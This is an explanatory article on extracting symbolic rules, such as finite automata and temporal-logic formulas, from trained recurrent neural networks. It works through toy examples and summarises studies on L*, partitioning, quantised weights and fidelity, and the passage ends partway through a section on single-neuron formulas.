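# Extracting Symbolic Formulas from Recurrent Neural Networks, and Training with Quantised Weights to Make Extraction Exact

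## What does it mean to extract a formula from a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes sequences, such as text or sensor readings, one step at a time. From each step to the next it passes a hidden state, which is a vector of real numbers that stores its memory of the sequence so far. A trained RNN can classify sequences accurately, but it consists of a large collection of weights, and the weights alone do not show what rule it uses. Formula extraction is the attempt to write that rule in symbolic form, such as a finite automaton or a formula of temporal logic, which a person can read and a program can check.

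### The network and its hidden state

In its plainest form an RNN computes, at each step $t$,

$$h_t = \sigma_h(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b), \qquad o_t = \sigma_o(V h_t + c).$$

The input at step $t$ is $x_t$, the hidden state is $h_t$ and the output is $o_t$. Training adjusts the weight matrices $W$, $U$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ and $c$. The functions $\sigma$ are fixed, and often map any number into a limited range. The same weights apply at every step, so a network of fixed size can process a sequence of any length. Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, use a variant that feeds back the previous output $o_{t-1}$ instead of the previous hidden state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, define a classifying RNN more abstractly by two functions, one that computes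 the new state from the old state and the new input, and one that classifies each state as "accept" or "reject".

A toy network with one hidden number shows the mechanism. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, let the hidden value start at 0, and let

$$h_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,x_t + 0.8\,h_{t-1}).$$

The network accepts a string if the final hidden value is at least 0.5. On 0010 the hidden value goes from 0 to 0, 0.7 and 0.56, and the network accepts. On 0100 it goes from 0 to 0.7, 0.56 and 0.448, and the network rejects. Each 0 shrinks the stored value by a fifth, so a single 1 keeps the value above 0.5 for only two steps, including the step that reads the 1.

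### Finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states and one fixed transition for each state and input symbol. It begins in a start state and accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. For example, a DFA with two states, "not yet" and "seen", can accept exactly the binary strings that contain a 1. It starts in "not yet", stays there on every 0, and moves to "seen", the accepting state, on the first 1. It then stays in "seen" for the rest of the string.

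Like an automaton, an RNN uses a fixed function to move from state to state as it reads symbols. Researchers noticed this similarity in the late 1980s, and according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), it motivated the first attempts to extract automata from trained networks. But Weiss and colleagues describe a classifying RNN as a deterministic state machine that may have infinitely many states. After a single 1, the toy network's hidden value goes through 0.7, 0.56, 0.448, 0.3584 and so on without ever repeating, while the automaton stays in the state "seen". Extracting an automaton from the network therefore requires deciding which hidden values count as the same state.

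### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, which treats time as a single sequence of steps, for checking computer programs. The definitions below are the usual ones for finite sequences and follow *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026). In them, p and q stand for any statements that are true or false at each step.

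| Operator | It holds at the present step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| once p | p held at some step up to and including now | The brakes have come on at least once. |
| historically p | p held at every step up to and including now | The train has kept under the speed limit so far. |
| p since q | q held at some step up to now, and p has held at every step after it | The warning light has been on since the door opened. |
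| eventually p | p holds now or at some later step | The train will stop at some point. |
| always p | p holds now and at every later step | The train will keep under the limit from now on. |
| p until q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one | The warning light stays on until the door closes. |

The operators combine and nest. "Once (p and q), and r now" is true when p and q held together at some step and r holds now. Some operators are shorthand for others; for example, "historically p" means the same as "not once not p". Definitions also differ slightly. The network cell that Fronda and Abbas build for "since" also requires p to hold at the step where q held, so in the example the light would already have to be on when the door opens.

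Past-time operators suit an RNN because at step $t$ it has received only the inputs up to $t$. Each mirrors a future-time operator: *once* mirrors *eventually*, *historically* mirrors *always*, and *since* mirrors *until*. *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019) proves that swapping every operator in a formula for its mirror image gives a formula that accepts exactly the reversals of the sequences the original accepts. Fronda and Abbas use this symmetry to obtain future-time formulas by feeding signals backwards into a past-time network.

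Changing the operators while keeping the sequence in its original order is harder. The two logics can express exactly the same properties when past-time formulas are evaluated at the last step of a finite sequence and future-time formulas at the first. But Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) point out in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that translating from one logic to the other can make a formula exponentially longer.

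Every formula of either logic has an equivalent finite automaton. For past-time formulas, Aminof and colleagues cite an upper bound on the number of states that is exponential in the formula's length. "Once 1" corresponds to the two-state automaton above. Some automata have no equivalent formula, because temporal logic with these operators can express only the "star-free" languages, a subset of those that automata can recognise. For example, no formula of this logic is equivalent to the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s. Extracting formulas instead of automata therefore limits which rules can be found.

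### Robustness

Signal temporal logic describes real-valued signals such as speed, temperature and heart rate. Its basic statements are thresholds, such as "speed below 30". Its past-time version (ptSTL) uses the operators "once", "historically" and "since". Besides being true or false, a formula has a robustness, which is a number whose sign indicates whether the signal satisfies the formula and whose size indicates by what margin.

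The calculation starts by turning each threshold statement into a number. For example, $s > 1$ becomes $s - 1$ in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026). "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Historically" takes the smallest value over all steps so far, and "once" takes the largest.

Suppose a train's speed at four steps is 22, 27, 29 and 24 metres per second, and the formula is "historically, speed below 30". The margins are 8, 3, 1 and 6. The robustness is their minimum, 1, so the formula holds, and it would still hold if every reading were off by less than 1. If the third reading were 31, its margin and the robustness would both be −1, and the formula would fail by one metre per second.

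*Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) states that the sign of the robustness determines whether a formula holds. When the robustness is exactly zero, the answer depends on whether the thresholds are strict.

Robustness matters for RNNs because it can be computed step by step with very little memory. The robustness of "historically" is $r_t = \min(m_t, r_{t-1})$, where $m_t$ is the margin at step $t$. This recurrent update stores only one number, and for the original four speeds it gives 8, 3, 1 and 1. Fronda and Abbas build their network, FERNN (Formula Extractable RNN), from cells that compute updates like this one.

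### Accuracy, fidelity and exactness

An extracted rule can match the data, the network, or both. Accuracy concerns the data: it is how often a classifier gives the label on record. For temporal formulas researchers usually report the complement, the misclassification rate (MCR). Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, compute it by counting the positive examples that violate the formula and the negative examples that satisfy it, then dividing by the number of all examples. Fidelity concerns the network: it is how often the rule gives the same answer as the network it came from, whether or not that answer is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, define both measures formally. For $n$ test inputs $x$ with labels $y(x)$, a network $f$ and a rule $r$, their definitions come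 to

$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \frac{\#\{x : r(x) = y(x)\}}{n}, \qquad \text{fidelity}(r) = \frac{\#\{x : r(x) = f(x)\}}{n}.$$

Exact extraction is a stronger demand than either. It requires $r(x) = f(x)$ on every permitted input, including those that nobody has tested.

The toy network can show how much these differ. Suppose the correct label is "accept" for every string that contains a 1, and the test set has five strings. Rule A is "once 1", and Rule B is "a 1 in the last two steps".

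| String | Label | Final hidden value | Network | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | reject | 0 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0001 | accept | 0.70 | accept | accept | accept |
| 0010 | accept | 0.56 | accept | accept | accept |
| 0100 | accept | 0.45 | reject | accept | reject |
| 1000 | accept | 0.36 | reject | accept | reject |
| **Accuracy** | | | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| **Fidelity** | | | | 60% | 100% |

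Rule A classifies strings more accurately than rule B but describes the network less accurately. Rule B matches the network's output on every test string, including those the network gets wrong, but it is still not exact. On the untested string 1100, the hidden value ends at 0.64, so the network accepts, while rule B rejects. For strings of length four, the rule "a 1 in the last two steps, or a 1 in both of the first two" is exact, as trying all sixteen strings confirms. But an RNN takes strings of any length, so testing cannot establish exactness in general. That requires a proof or a network whose construction guarantees it.

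With only two labels, a rule is wrong exactly when its label matches a wrong label from the network or differs from a correct one. If the network is wrong on a share $e$ of the inputs and the rule differs from it on a share $d$, the rule's error is therefore between $|e - d|$ and $e + d$. Rule A differs from the network only where the network is wrong, so each difference corrects an error.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that automata extracted from some small networks classified long strings better than the networks themselves. In a 2018 paper, the same group reported a case where the automaton was much worse. They flipped the labels of four training strings, trained several kinds of RNN and extracted an automaton from each. One network reached an accuracy of 0.99, but its automaton had a fidelity of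 only 0.40, meaning that it agreed with the network on 40% of the strings. Since the network was almost always right, the automaton must have been wrong on most of the strings. The fidelity figure comes from a single trial, and fidelity rose when the researchers divided the hidden states more finely.

High fidelity to the network is little guarantee of accuracy on the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear stand-ins to networks that predict numbers. Some matched their network closely but predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Fidelity also depends on the choice of test inputs. Rule B, for example, agrees with the toy network on all five strings in the table but on only fifteen of the sixteen strings of length four. For this reason, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs.

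An exact rule has the same accuracy as the network it was extracted from. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that decomposes a neural network completely into a list of rules. The full list always agrees with the network, so it makes the same errors on test data. A shortened list is easier to read but loses some fidelity and a little accuracy. Even when a network gets a perfect test score, an exact rule extracted from it may not be the one the designer intended. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to 100% accuracy on both training and test data, then found by extraction that some had not learned the intended language.

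### Discrete weights, activations and states

Quantisation replaces a continuous range of values with a small set, such as 0, 1 and −1. In an RNN it can apply to the weights, the activations (the numbers that neurons pass on), or the hidden state (the activations that the network carries over to the next step). It can happen during or after training, and these choices lead to different kinds of rule.

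Quantising the hidden state is a step towards extracting an automaton. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 turns the hidden vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) into the code (1, 0, 0). With two bins for each of $n$ hidden units, there are at most $2^n$ codes, and each can serve as a state of the automaton. If the threshold is applied after training, however, the codes only label regions of the hidden space, and the network still computes with the real values. In the toy network, the values 0.7 and 1 share the code 1, but after two more 0s they become 0.448 and 0.64, which have the codes 0 and 1.

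Quantised weights let us see which inputs a neuron uses, since a weight of 0 drops an input and a weight of 1 passes it on unchanged. They do not by themselves make the number of states finite. For example, every weight in the update $h_t = x_t + h_{t-1}$ is 1, but it counts the 1s in a string without limit. FERNN quantises the weights that choose between candidate subformulas and leaves the thresholds in the basic statements as real numbers.

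Quantising the weights after training takes little computation, because the network needs no retraining. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, report that it works well at around 8 bits per weight and becomes fragile at around 4. Rounding can produce a combination of weights with a high error even when a nearby combination has a low one. Quantising during training takes more computation but often recovers the lost accuracy.

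Rounding the toy network's weights of 0.7 and 0.8 to 1 gives $h_t = \min(1, x_t + h_{t-1})$, which computes exactly "once 1". But the formula is exact only for the rounded network, and the original still rejects 0100. If training uses the rounded weights throughout, the same network learns the task and yields the formula.

Rounded weights are difficult to train with gradient descent, the usual method, which moves each weight by small amounts in the direction that lowers the error. A small change to a weight of 0.7 leaves its rounded value at 1, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. The straight-through estimator uses the rounded values in the forward pass but updates the underlying real values as if no rounding had occurred. Small updates add up in the real value until it crosses a rounding boundary, and then the rounded value changes. The resulting gradient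 is only a substitute for the true one, and *StableQAT* (2026) attributes biased and unstable training to this mismatch, especially at very low precision.

The technique comes from efforts to reduce the computing resources that neural networks need. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) named it in a study of networks that switch off large parts of themselves to save computation. Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), in *BinaryConnect*, then trained networks whose weights were all +1 or −1 in the forward and backward passes, and kept real-valued weights for the updates. They wanted to replace multiplications with additions, which need less chip area and energy. This did not have to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the error rate was 9.90% with binary weights and 10.64%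 for the same network with ordinary weights and no other safeguard against overfitting. *Binarized Neural Networks* (2016) extended the method to activations. Fronda and Abbas adapted their quantisation step from XNOR-Net, a binary image classifier of the same period, and used it to choose the operators in a logical formula, a use XNOR-Net's designers had not pursued.

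## How are rules read out of a network trained with ordinary weights?

Ordinary training produces a network with real-valued weights and hidden states, with no clear boundaries between the hidden states that would correspond to different automaton states. The two main approaches are to divide the space of hidden states into a finite number of cells and treat each cell as an automaton state, or to feed the network chosen strings and build an automaton from its outputs. Several later methods combine the two.

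### Partitioning the hidden states

Partitioning methods go back to the early 1990s and follow much the same steps, which Wang and colleagues set out in their 2017 study:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the hidden states into cells. Each cell becomes a state of the automaton.
3. For each cell and input symbol, find the cell that the network moves to next. These moves become the transitions.
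4. Merge states that give the same answers whatever symbols follow. A standard algorithm does this and returns the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings.

Omlin and Giles (1996) formed the cells with a grid. According to Weiss and colleagues, the method divides the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals and searches outwards from the network's initial hidden state. The first hidden state found in each cell represents the whole cell, and the search continues from it.

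The toy network, with update $h_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,x_t + 0.8\,h_{t-1})$ and threshold 0.5, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its values are split into two cells, one below 0.5 and one from 0.5 up. The search starts at 0 in the lower cell. Reading a 0 leaves the value there, and reading a 1 leads to 0.7 in the upper cell. From 0.7, a 0 leads to 0.56 and a 1 leads to 1, both in the upper cell, so the search ends. The result is the two-state automaton for "once 1", which accepts 0100 although the network rejects it. The error arises because 0.7 represents the whole upper cell, which also contains 0.56, and reading a 0 at 0.56 lowers the value to 0.448, in the lower cell.

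A finer grid helps but does not remove the problem. With ten intervals, the search reaches nine cells, and merging reduces them to six states. The new automaton classifies 0100 correctly but wrongly accepts 100001000, for which the network's hidden value ends at 0.476.

Finer grids also take more computation, because $n$ hidden units with $q$ intervals each give $q^n$ cells. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with 8 hidden values. When Weiss and colleagues tried it with $q = 2$ on networks of 50 or more units, the grid had at least $2^{50}$ cells, and they could not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, yet they could process almost no strings of length 1,000 because transitions were missing. On the strings they could process, they often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, but this may be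 only because nearly every hidden state the search reached had its own cell.

Clustering, usually with k-means, avoids the explosion because it sorts the recorded hidden states into $K$ groups around $K$ centres, however many hidden units there are. Hidden states in the same group can lead to different groups on the same symbol, so Wang and colleagues count the observed transitions and keep only the most frequent one for each group and symbol. The user must choose $K$ in advance. If it is too small, k-means merges states that should be separate, and the network appears to move unpredictably between groups even though its update is deterministic.

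Kolen (1994) raised the more basic objection that in some networks, small differences between hidden states grow with every step, so two points in the same cell can end up far apart. It takes experiments to find out whether this happens in practice.

### The Tomita grammars

Most of those experiments use seven small languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. Their correct automata are known, so a researcher can check whether an extracted automaton is exactly right. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also measured how close accepted strings are to rejected ones in each language. The fourth column below gives the average number of symbols that must change to reverse the label of a string of length 14, with accepted and rejected strings counting equally.

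| Grammar | Strings accepted | States in the smallest automaton | Average changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 4.00 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 1.30 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 1.22 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
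| 7 | a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly empty | 5 | 1.75 |

In the 2017 study, Wang and colleagues used only second-order RNNs. These compute each new hidden value from products of old hidden values and inputs:

$$h_i^{t+1} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_j^t\, x_k^t\Big).$$

Here $g$ is a fixed function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only one input $x_k$ is 1 at each step and the rest are 0, so the network in effect uses a separate weight matrix for each symbol, much as an automaton has separate transitions for each symbol. For every grammar, the researchers trained ten networks from different random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each network for each $K$ from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per grammar. They counted an extraction as correct if the automaton classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100%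 on grammar 1, 50% on grammar 3 and 75% on average over the seven grammars.

The figure for grammar 3 is low partly because runs with $K$ below 6 could not succeed. Training left out the shortest strings, so the automaton that fitted the data needed six states. With a large enough $K$, the random starting state made little difference, which counts against Kolen's worry for these networks.

Extraction sometimes succeeded before training had finished. After ten passes through the training data for grammar 3, one network classified 99% of short test strings correctly but only 9% of strings of length 200, yet the automaton extracted from it was already correct. For grammar 5, however, the network needed about 800 passes, and no earlier extraction was correct.

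The 2018 comparison repeated the 130 extractions on five kinds of network with similar numbers of weights: second-order RNNs, plain RNNs (also called Elman networks), MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. MI-RNNs approximate the second-order products with fewer weights. LSTMs and GRUs, the most widely used types at the time, have "gates" that control how much of the old hidden state is kept at each step. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data.

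On the five easier grammars, every kind of network yielded the correct automaton at least sometimes, but except on grammar 1 the success rate rarely exceeded 50%. Nearly correct automata were much more common than correct ones. On grammar 2, automata from plain RNNs were close to 100% accurate, but only about one in ten was fully correct.

On grammars 5 and 6, Wang and colleagues extracted no correct automaton from plain RNNs, LSTMs or GRUs. Second-order RNNs succeeded on both. MI-RNNs succeeded on grammar 6, but the paper is inconsistent about grammar 5, listing them once as a success and once as a failure. These two languages are hard because a single change to a string can reverse its label. In grammar 5, changing any symbol of an accepted string makes the number of 0s and the number of 1s both odd, so the network has to take account of every symbol.

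The failure with LSTMs and GRUs is surprising because these networks had learned their training data perfectly, and faster than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks' hidden states may not form clusters separated by Euclidean distance, as k-means requires. Weiss and colleagues used a different method and recovered the correct automaton from GRUs for all seven grammars, in under two seconds each. This supports the idea that the extraction was at fault, although their networks were larger.

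### Learning an automaton from queries

Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown regular language (one that some finite automaton accepts exactly) by sending two kinds of query to a source called the teacher. In a membership query, L* submits a string, and the teacher says whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, L* submits an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

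L* stores the answers in a table. Each row stands for a beginning of a string, each column for an ending, and each entry is the label of the string they form together. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. When adding any symbol to any beginning gives a row already in the table, the table defines an automaton, which L* submits as an equivalence query.

Suppose the toy network is the teacher and, for now, answers equivalence queries perfectly. The table starts with the empty string as its only beginning and ending. The network rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so 1 needs its own row. It also accepts 10 and 11, so the table does not distinguish them from 1. The first automaton therefore has two states and accepts every string that contains a 1.

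The teacher returns the counterexample 100, which the network rejects. From it L* derives the new ending 0, which separates 1 from 10: a further 0 leaves the network accepting after 1 but not after 10. The table now reads:

| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added |
|---|---|---|
| empty string | reject | reject |
| 1 | accept | accept |
| 10 | accept | reject |

Reading a 0 after 10 gives 100, which has the same row as the empty string. Reading a 1 in any state leads to the same row as 1. The second automaton therefore has three states and accepts the strings with a 1 in the last two steps. This is also wrong, because the network accepts 1100. From this counterexample, L* adds the ending 00, which separates 11 from 1, and builds a third automaton with four states. That automaton accepts 110000, which the network rejects, so the process continues. If the teacher were the rounded network $h_t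 = \min(1, x_t + h_{t-1})$, L* would stop at its first automaton, which matches that network exactly.

With a perfect teacher and a regular language, L* always ends with the smallest correct automaton. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary RNN and an automaton accept the same strings. Testing random strings is one substitute, but it becomes slow when the two differ only on rare strings.

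### Refining a partition to find counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues use a partition of the network's state space to search for counterexamples. They explore the partition's cells and the proposed automaton in parallel, starting each from its initial state and applying the same symbols to both. Two kinds of conflict can appear.

If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, the method returns that string to L* as a counterexample. The other conflict occurs when one cell matches two different states of the automaton. Because L* proposes only minimal automata, there must be an ending that the automaton accepts from one of those states and rejects from the other. The method adds this ending to the strings that led into the cell and runs the results through the network. If the network and the automaton classify any of them differently, the method has found a counterexample.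 Otherwise, the cell is too coarse and the method splits it.

In the toy network, for example, the values 0.7 (after reading 1) and 0.56 (after reading 10) might share a cell. They belong to different states in the three-state automaton, because adding a 0 to each string gives 10, which the automaton accepts, and 100, which it rejects. The network classifies both strings the same way as the automaton, so the method puts 0.7 and 0.56 in different cells.

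Weiss and colleagues use a support vector machine for most splits. This classifier places a curved boundary as far as possible from the points on either side, and each such split adds one cell. The first split is coarser and faster. It cuts the space along the ten hidden units that differ most, which can create up to 1,024 cells and makes the search less likely to stop at an automaton that is far too small.

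Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement, because the network has classified the string. Each state of the final automaton therefore reflects a distinction the network makes, so the automaton is never more complicated than the network's language requires. But it can be too simple. Suppose the toy network's cells are the values below 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.63, and above 0.63. The automaton read from these cells implements the rule "a 1 in the last two steps". It matches the three-state proposal, so the search ends without finding the error on 1100. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the partition and the automaton does not guarantee agreement with the network.

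### Fidelity and failure

In practice, fidelity was often very high. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on randomly generated languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states, and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases, extraction finished before the time limit and produced an automaton for exactly the language the network had been trained on. For GRUs, average fidelity was at least 99.8% in every group of three networks, even on strings of length 1,000. LSTMs did slightly worse. One extraction stopped at an automaton with only two states, which lowered its group's average to about 93%.

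A harder test used balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can accept in full because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. Each proposed automaton was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample typically raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata extracted from a GRU and an LSTM were correct to depth 8 and agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With random sampling in place of the partition, the automata reached depths of only 2 and 3, and agreement fell to 87% and 94%. Using the partition also uncovered an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

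The clearest failure involved an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but the search soon showed that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds L* produced an automaton with 134 states, and the next refinement timed out. The 134-state automaton did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something so complicated that no small automaton could represent it.

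Size alone does not explain the failure. Before time ran out, the same method extracted a 441-state automaton from a GRU trained on simple bracketed lists. The automaton agreed with the network on all the training strings and all the sampled ones. But a person could hardly read it as an explanation, especially when a correct rule for the intended language needs only a few states.

### Splitting with hyperplanes

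Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep L* but replace the support vector machine with a simpler cut. To separate two hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, they use the flat boundary halfway between them:

$$z \cdot x + b = 0, \qquad z = h_2 - h_1, \qquad b = -z \cdot \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}.$$

The sign of $z \cdot x + b$ determines which side of the cut a hidden state $x$ lies on. In the toy network, the cut between 0.56 and 0.7 falls at 0.63. Their search also differs. It goes through the possible strings in order and compares the automaton's answers with the network's, so it would find the error on 1100 that the partition alone can miss. It stops after ten seconds, or earlier if it has made more than ten splits without finding a counterexample or has reached strings more than five symbols longer than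 the last counterexample.

The researchers tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars and twenty other regular languages, using one small LSTM and one small GRU for each, with 16 hidden units per network. The automaton's reported fidelity was 100% for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs, measured on every string up to length 15, or up to length 10 for languages with three symbols. This is stronger evidence than a random sample, but it doesn't establish that the automaton matches the network on longer strings. The published figures are also rounded to two decimals, so 100% may not mean exact agreement.

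The worst result came from the language in which the fifth symbol from the end is a 1. The LSTM had learned it with 99% accuracy, but the extracted automaton had 28 states and a fidelity of only 68%. Although the rule is short to state, an automaton for it needs $2^5 = 32$ states, one for each combination of the last five symbols, and the extraction did not find them all in ten seconds.

On Grammar 5, by contrast, extraction worked but training had failed. Both networks reached only 83% accuracy. They accepted every string they should have, but also wrongly accepted about the same number of strings they should have rejected. The extracted four-state automata reproduced these mistakes with 100% fidelity.

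Extraction was also faster with hyperplanes, which make simpler cuts, than with support vector machines. The difference was statistically significant, though small for GRUs. Starting from a k-means partition reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall, because the clustering itself took time.

### Weighted automata

A DFA can only accept or reject, while many networks return a number, such as a probability or the strength of a sentiment. A weighted finite automaton handles such outputs. It has a vector $\alpha$ of initial weights, a vector $\beta$ of final weights and a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and its output for a string is

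$$f(\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \dots \sigma_n) = \alpha^\top A_{\sigma_1} A_{\sigma_2} \cdots A_{\sigma_n}\, \beta.$$

A small example counts the 1s in a string:

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \beta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each 1 in the string adds one to the top right entry of the product, and the vectors pick out that entry. Two weighted states are therefore enough to reproduce the network $h_t = x_t + h_{t-1}$, which would need infinitely many ordinary states.

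L* extends to this setting by filling the table with numbers and adding a state for a new row only if that row is not a weighted sum of existing rows. The smallest number of states is therefore the rank of the full table, which is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the counting example, every entry is the number of 1s in the beginning plus the number in the ending, so the table has rank 2.

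Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, applied this version of L* to RNNs. A trained network's outputs are slightly noisy, so their method ignores very small departures from an exact weighted sum. For equivalence queries, they fit a regression that predicts the automaton's weights from the network's hidden state. The regression directs the search towards strings that lead to unexplored regions, and any string on which the network's and automaton's outputs differ by at least 0.05 is a counterexample. The method treats the network and automaton as equivalent when the search has covered each region often enough, or when the most promising candidate is longer than any string the network would have been trained on.

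That declaration is not guaranteed to be correct, and the search may run forever. Still, the measured errors were small. Okudono and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1, then extracted new automata from the LSTMs. With one setting of the method, the mean squared error averaged 0.00044, or a typical difference of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search did about as well when it tried enough strings. The regression did clearly better when the training data excluded certain patterns, probably because it spent less time on strings for which the network's behaviour was arbitrary. The extracted automata also ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, so they can be useful as faster replacements even when nobody needs to read them.

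In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (December 2025), Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud proposed replacing the regression with a partition that the method refines as it runs. Each counterexample would add rows and columns to the table, and the automaton would come from the table's singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent parts. They had not yet implemented or tested the algorithm, and they expected only approximate agreement, within a tolerance the user sets.

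### Temporal-logic explanations

An automaton describes how to process a string step by step, which can obscure a simple rule. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, extract formulas of linear temporal logic instead. Their system, LEXR, treats the network as a black box. The user supplies a query $\psi$, itself a temporal-logic formula, and LEXR looks for a formula that holds for exactly the strings that satisfy $\psi$ and that the network accepts. If a network accepts strings made up of only a's or only b's, and the query is "eventually a", the right answer is "always a".

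LEXR alternates between proposing and testing. It uses a solver for logical constraints to find the smallest formula that fits all the examples collected so far, then compares this formula with the network on random strings. Any disagreement becomes a new example. In round $i$ the number of random strings is

$$r_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta) \right\rceil.$$

The experiments use $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, which means 74 strings in the first round, 88 in the second and about 14 more with each later round. If a formula passes, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ it is wrong on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings. This is because a formula with a larger error passes round $i$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{r_i} \le 2^{-i}\delta$, and these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$ over all rounds.

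This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, and none of the methods described above proves anything comparable about fidelity. It still falls well short of exactness, because it allows errors on up to 5% of strings at the settings used and applies only to the distribution from which the random strings are drawn. A formula could be wrong on every long string if the distribution rarely produces long strings. The guarantee also holds only if the procedure stops by itself. If no temporal-logic formula comes close enough to the network's behaviour, the procedure never stops, and the user has to halt it and take the latest proposal.

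Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR on six LSTMs with a limit of 400 seconds, repeating each extraction 250 times. They compared it with an earlier method by Mayr and Yovine, which extracts DFAs with the same kind of random test and guarantee. One network had learned to accept strings that contain an a. For the query "strings that contain a b", LEXR returned "eventually a, and eventually b" in about 13.5 seconds, with 100% fidelity on a separate test set. The earlier method's DFAs for the same query had 27 states on average and took 218 seconds to extract.

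For a network trained on balanced parentheses, LEXR reached 100% fidelity on nine of twelve queries, and no formula had more than eight distinct parts. The DFAs averaged 44 states or more. On the other three queries LEXR always ran out of time, and its last proposals had an average fidelity of 54%. It also failed on a query whose answer was a formula of only eight parts, "eventually c, and eventually a followed at once by b". Its unfinished proposals agreed with the network on 57% of strings, compared with 99% for DFAs of about 44 states. The time needed to find the smallest formula grows quickly, so LEXR may not find even a short one.

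In another case, a longer formula than expected revealed a fault in the network. Ghosh and Neider had trained the network to accept strings in which every a is immediately followed by b, and it had passed its test set. But LEXR's random tests found a string of about thirty symbols that broke the rule and that the network accepted, so LEXR returned a different formula. To obtain exact formulas, the researchers proposed replacing the random tests with conformance testing, which systematically checks a system against a model of its behaviour.

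## Why is extraction from continuous weights rarely exact?

Extraction methods often find a rule that agrees with the network on almost every tested string, but they seldom show that it agrees on every possible string. The reasons can be seen in networks small enough to work through by hand.

### A single neuron

Take a neuron with three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true). It fires when

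$$0.6a + 0.5b + 0.4c > 0.95.$$

No single input is enough to activate the neuron. Together, a and b give 1.1, a and c give 1.0, and b and c give 0.9, which is too little, so the neuron computes "a and (b or c)". Raising the threshold to 1.05 excludes the pair a and c, and the formula becomes "a and b". The exact numbers matter only when they change which combinations are enough, so every threshold from 0.9 to just below 1.0 gives "a and (b or c)".

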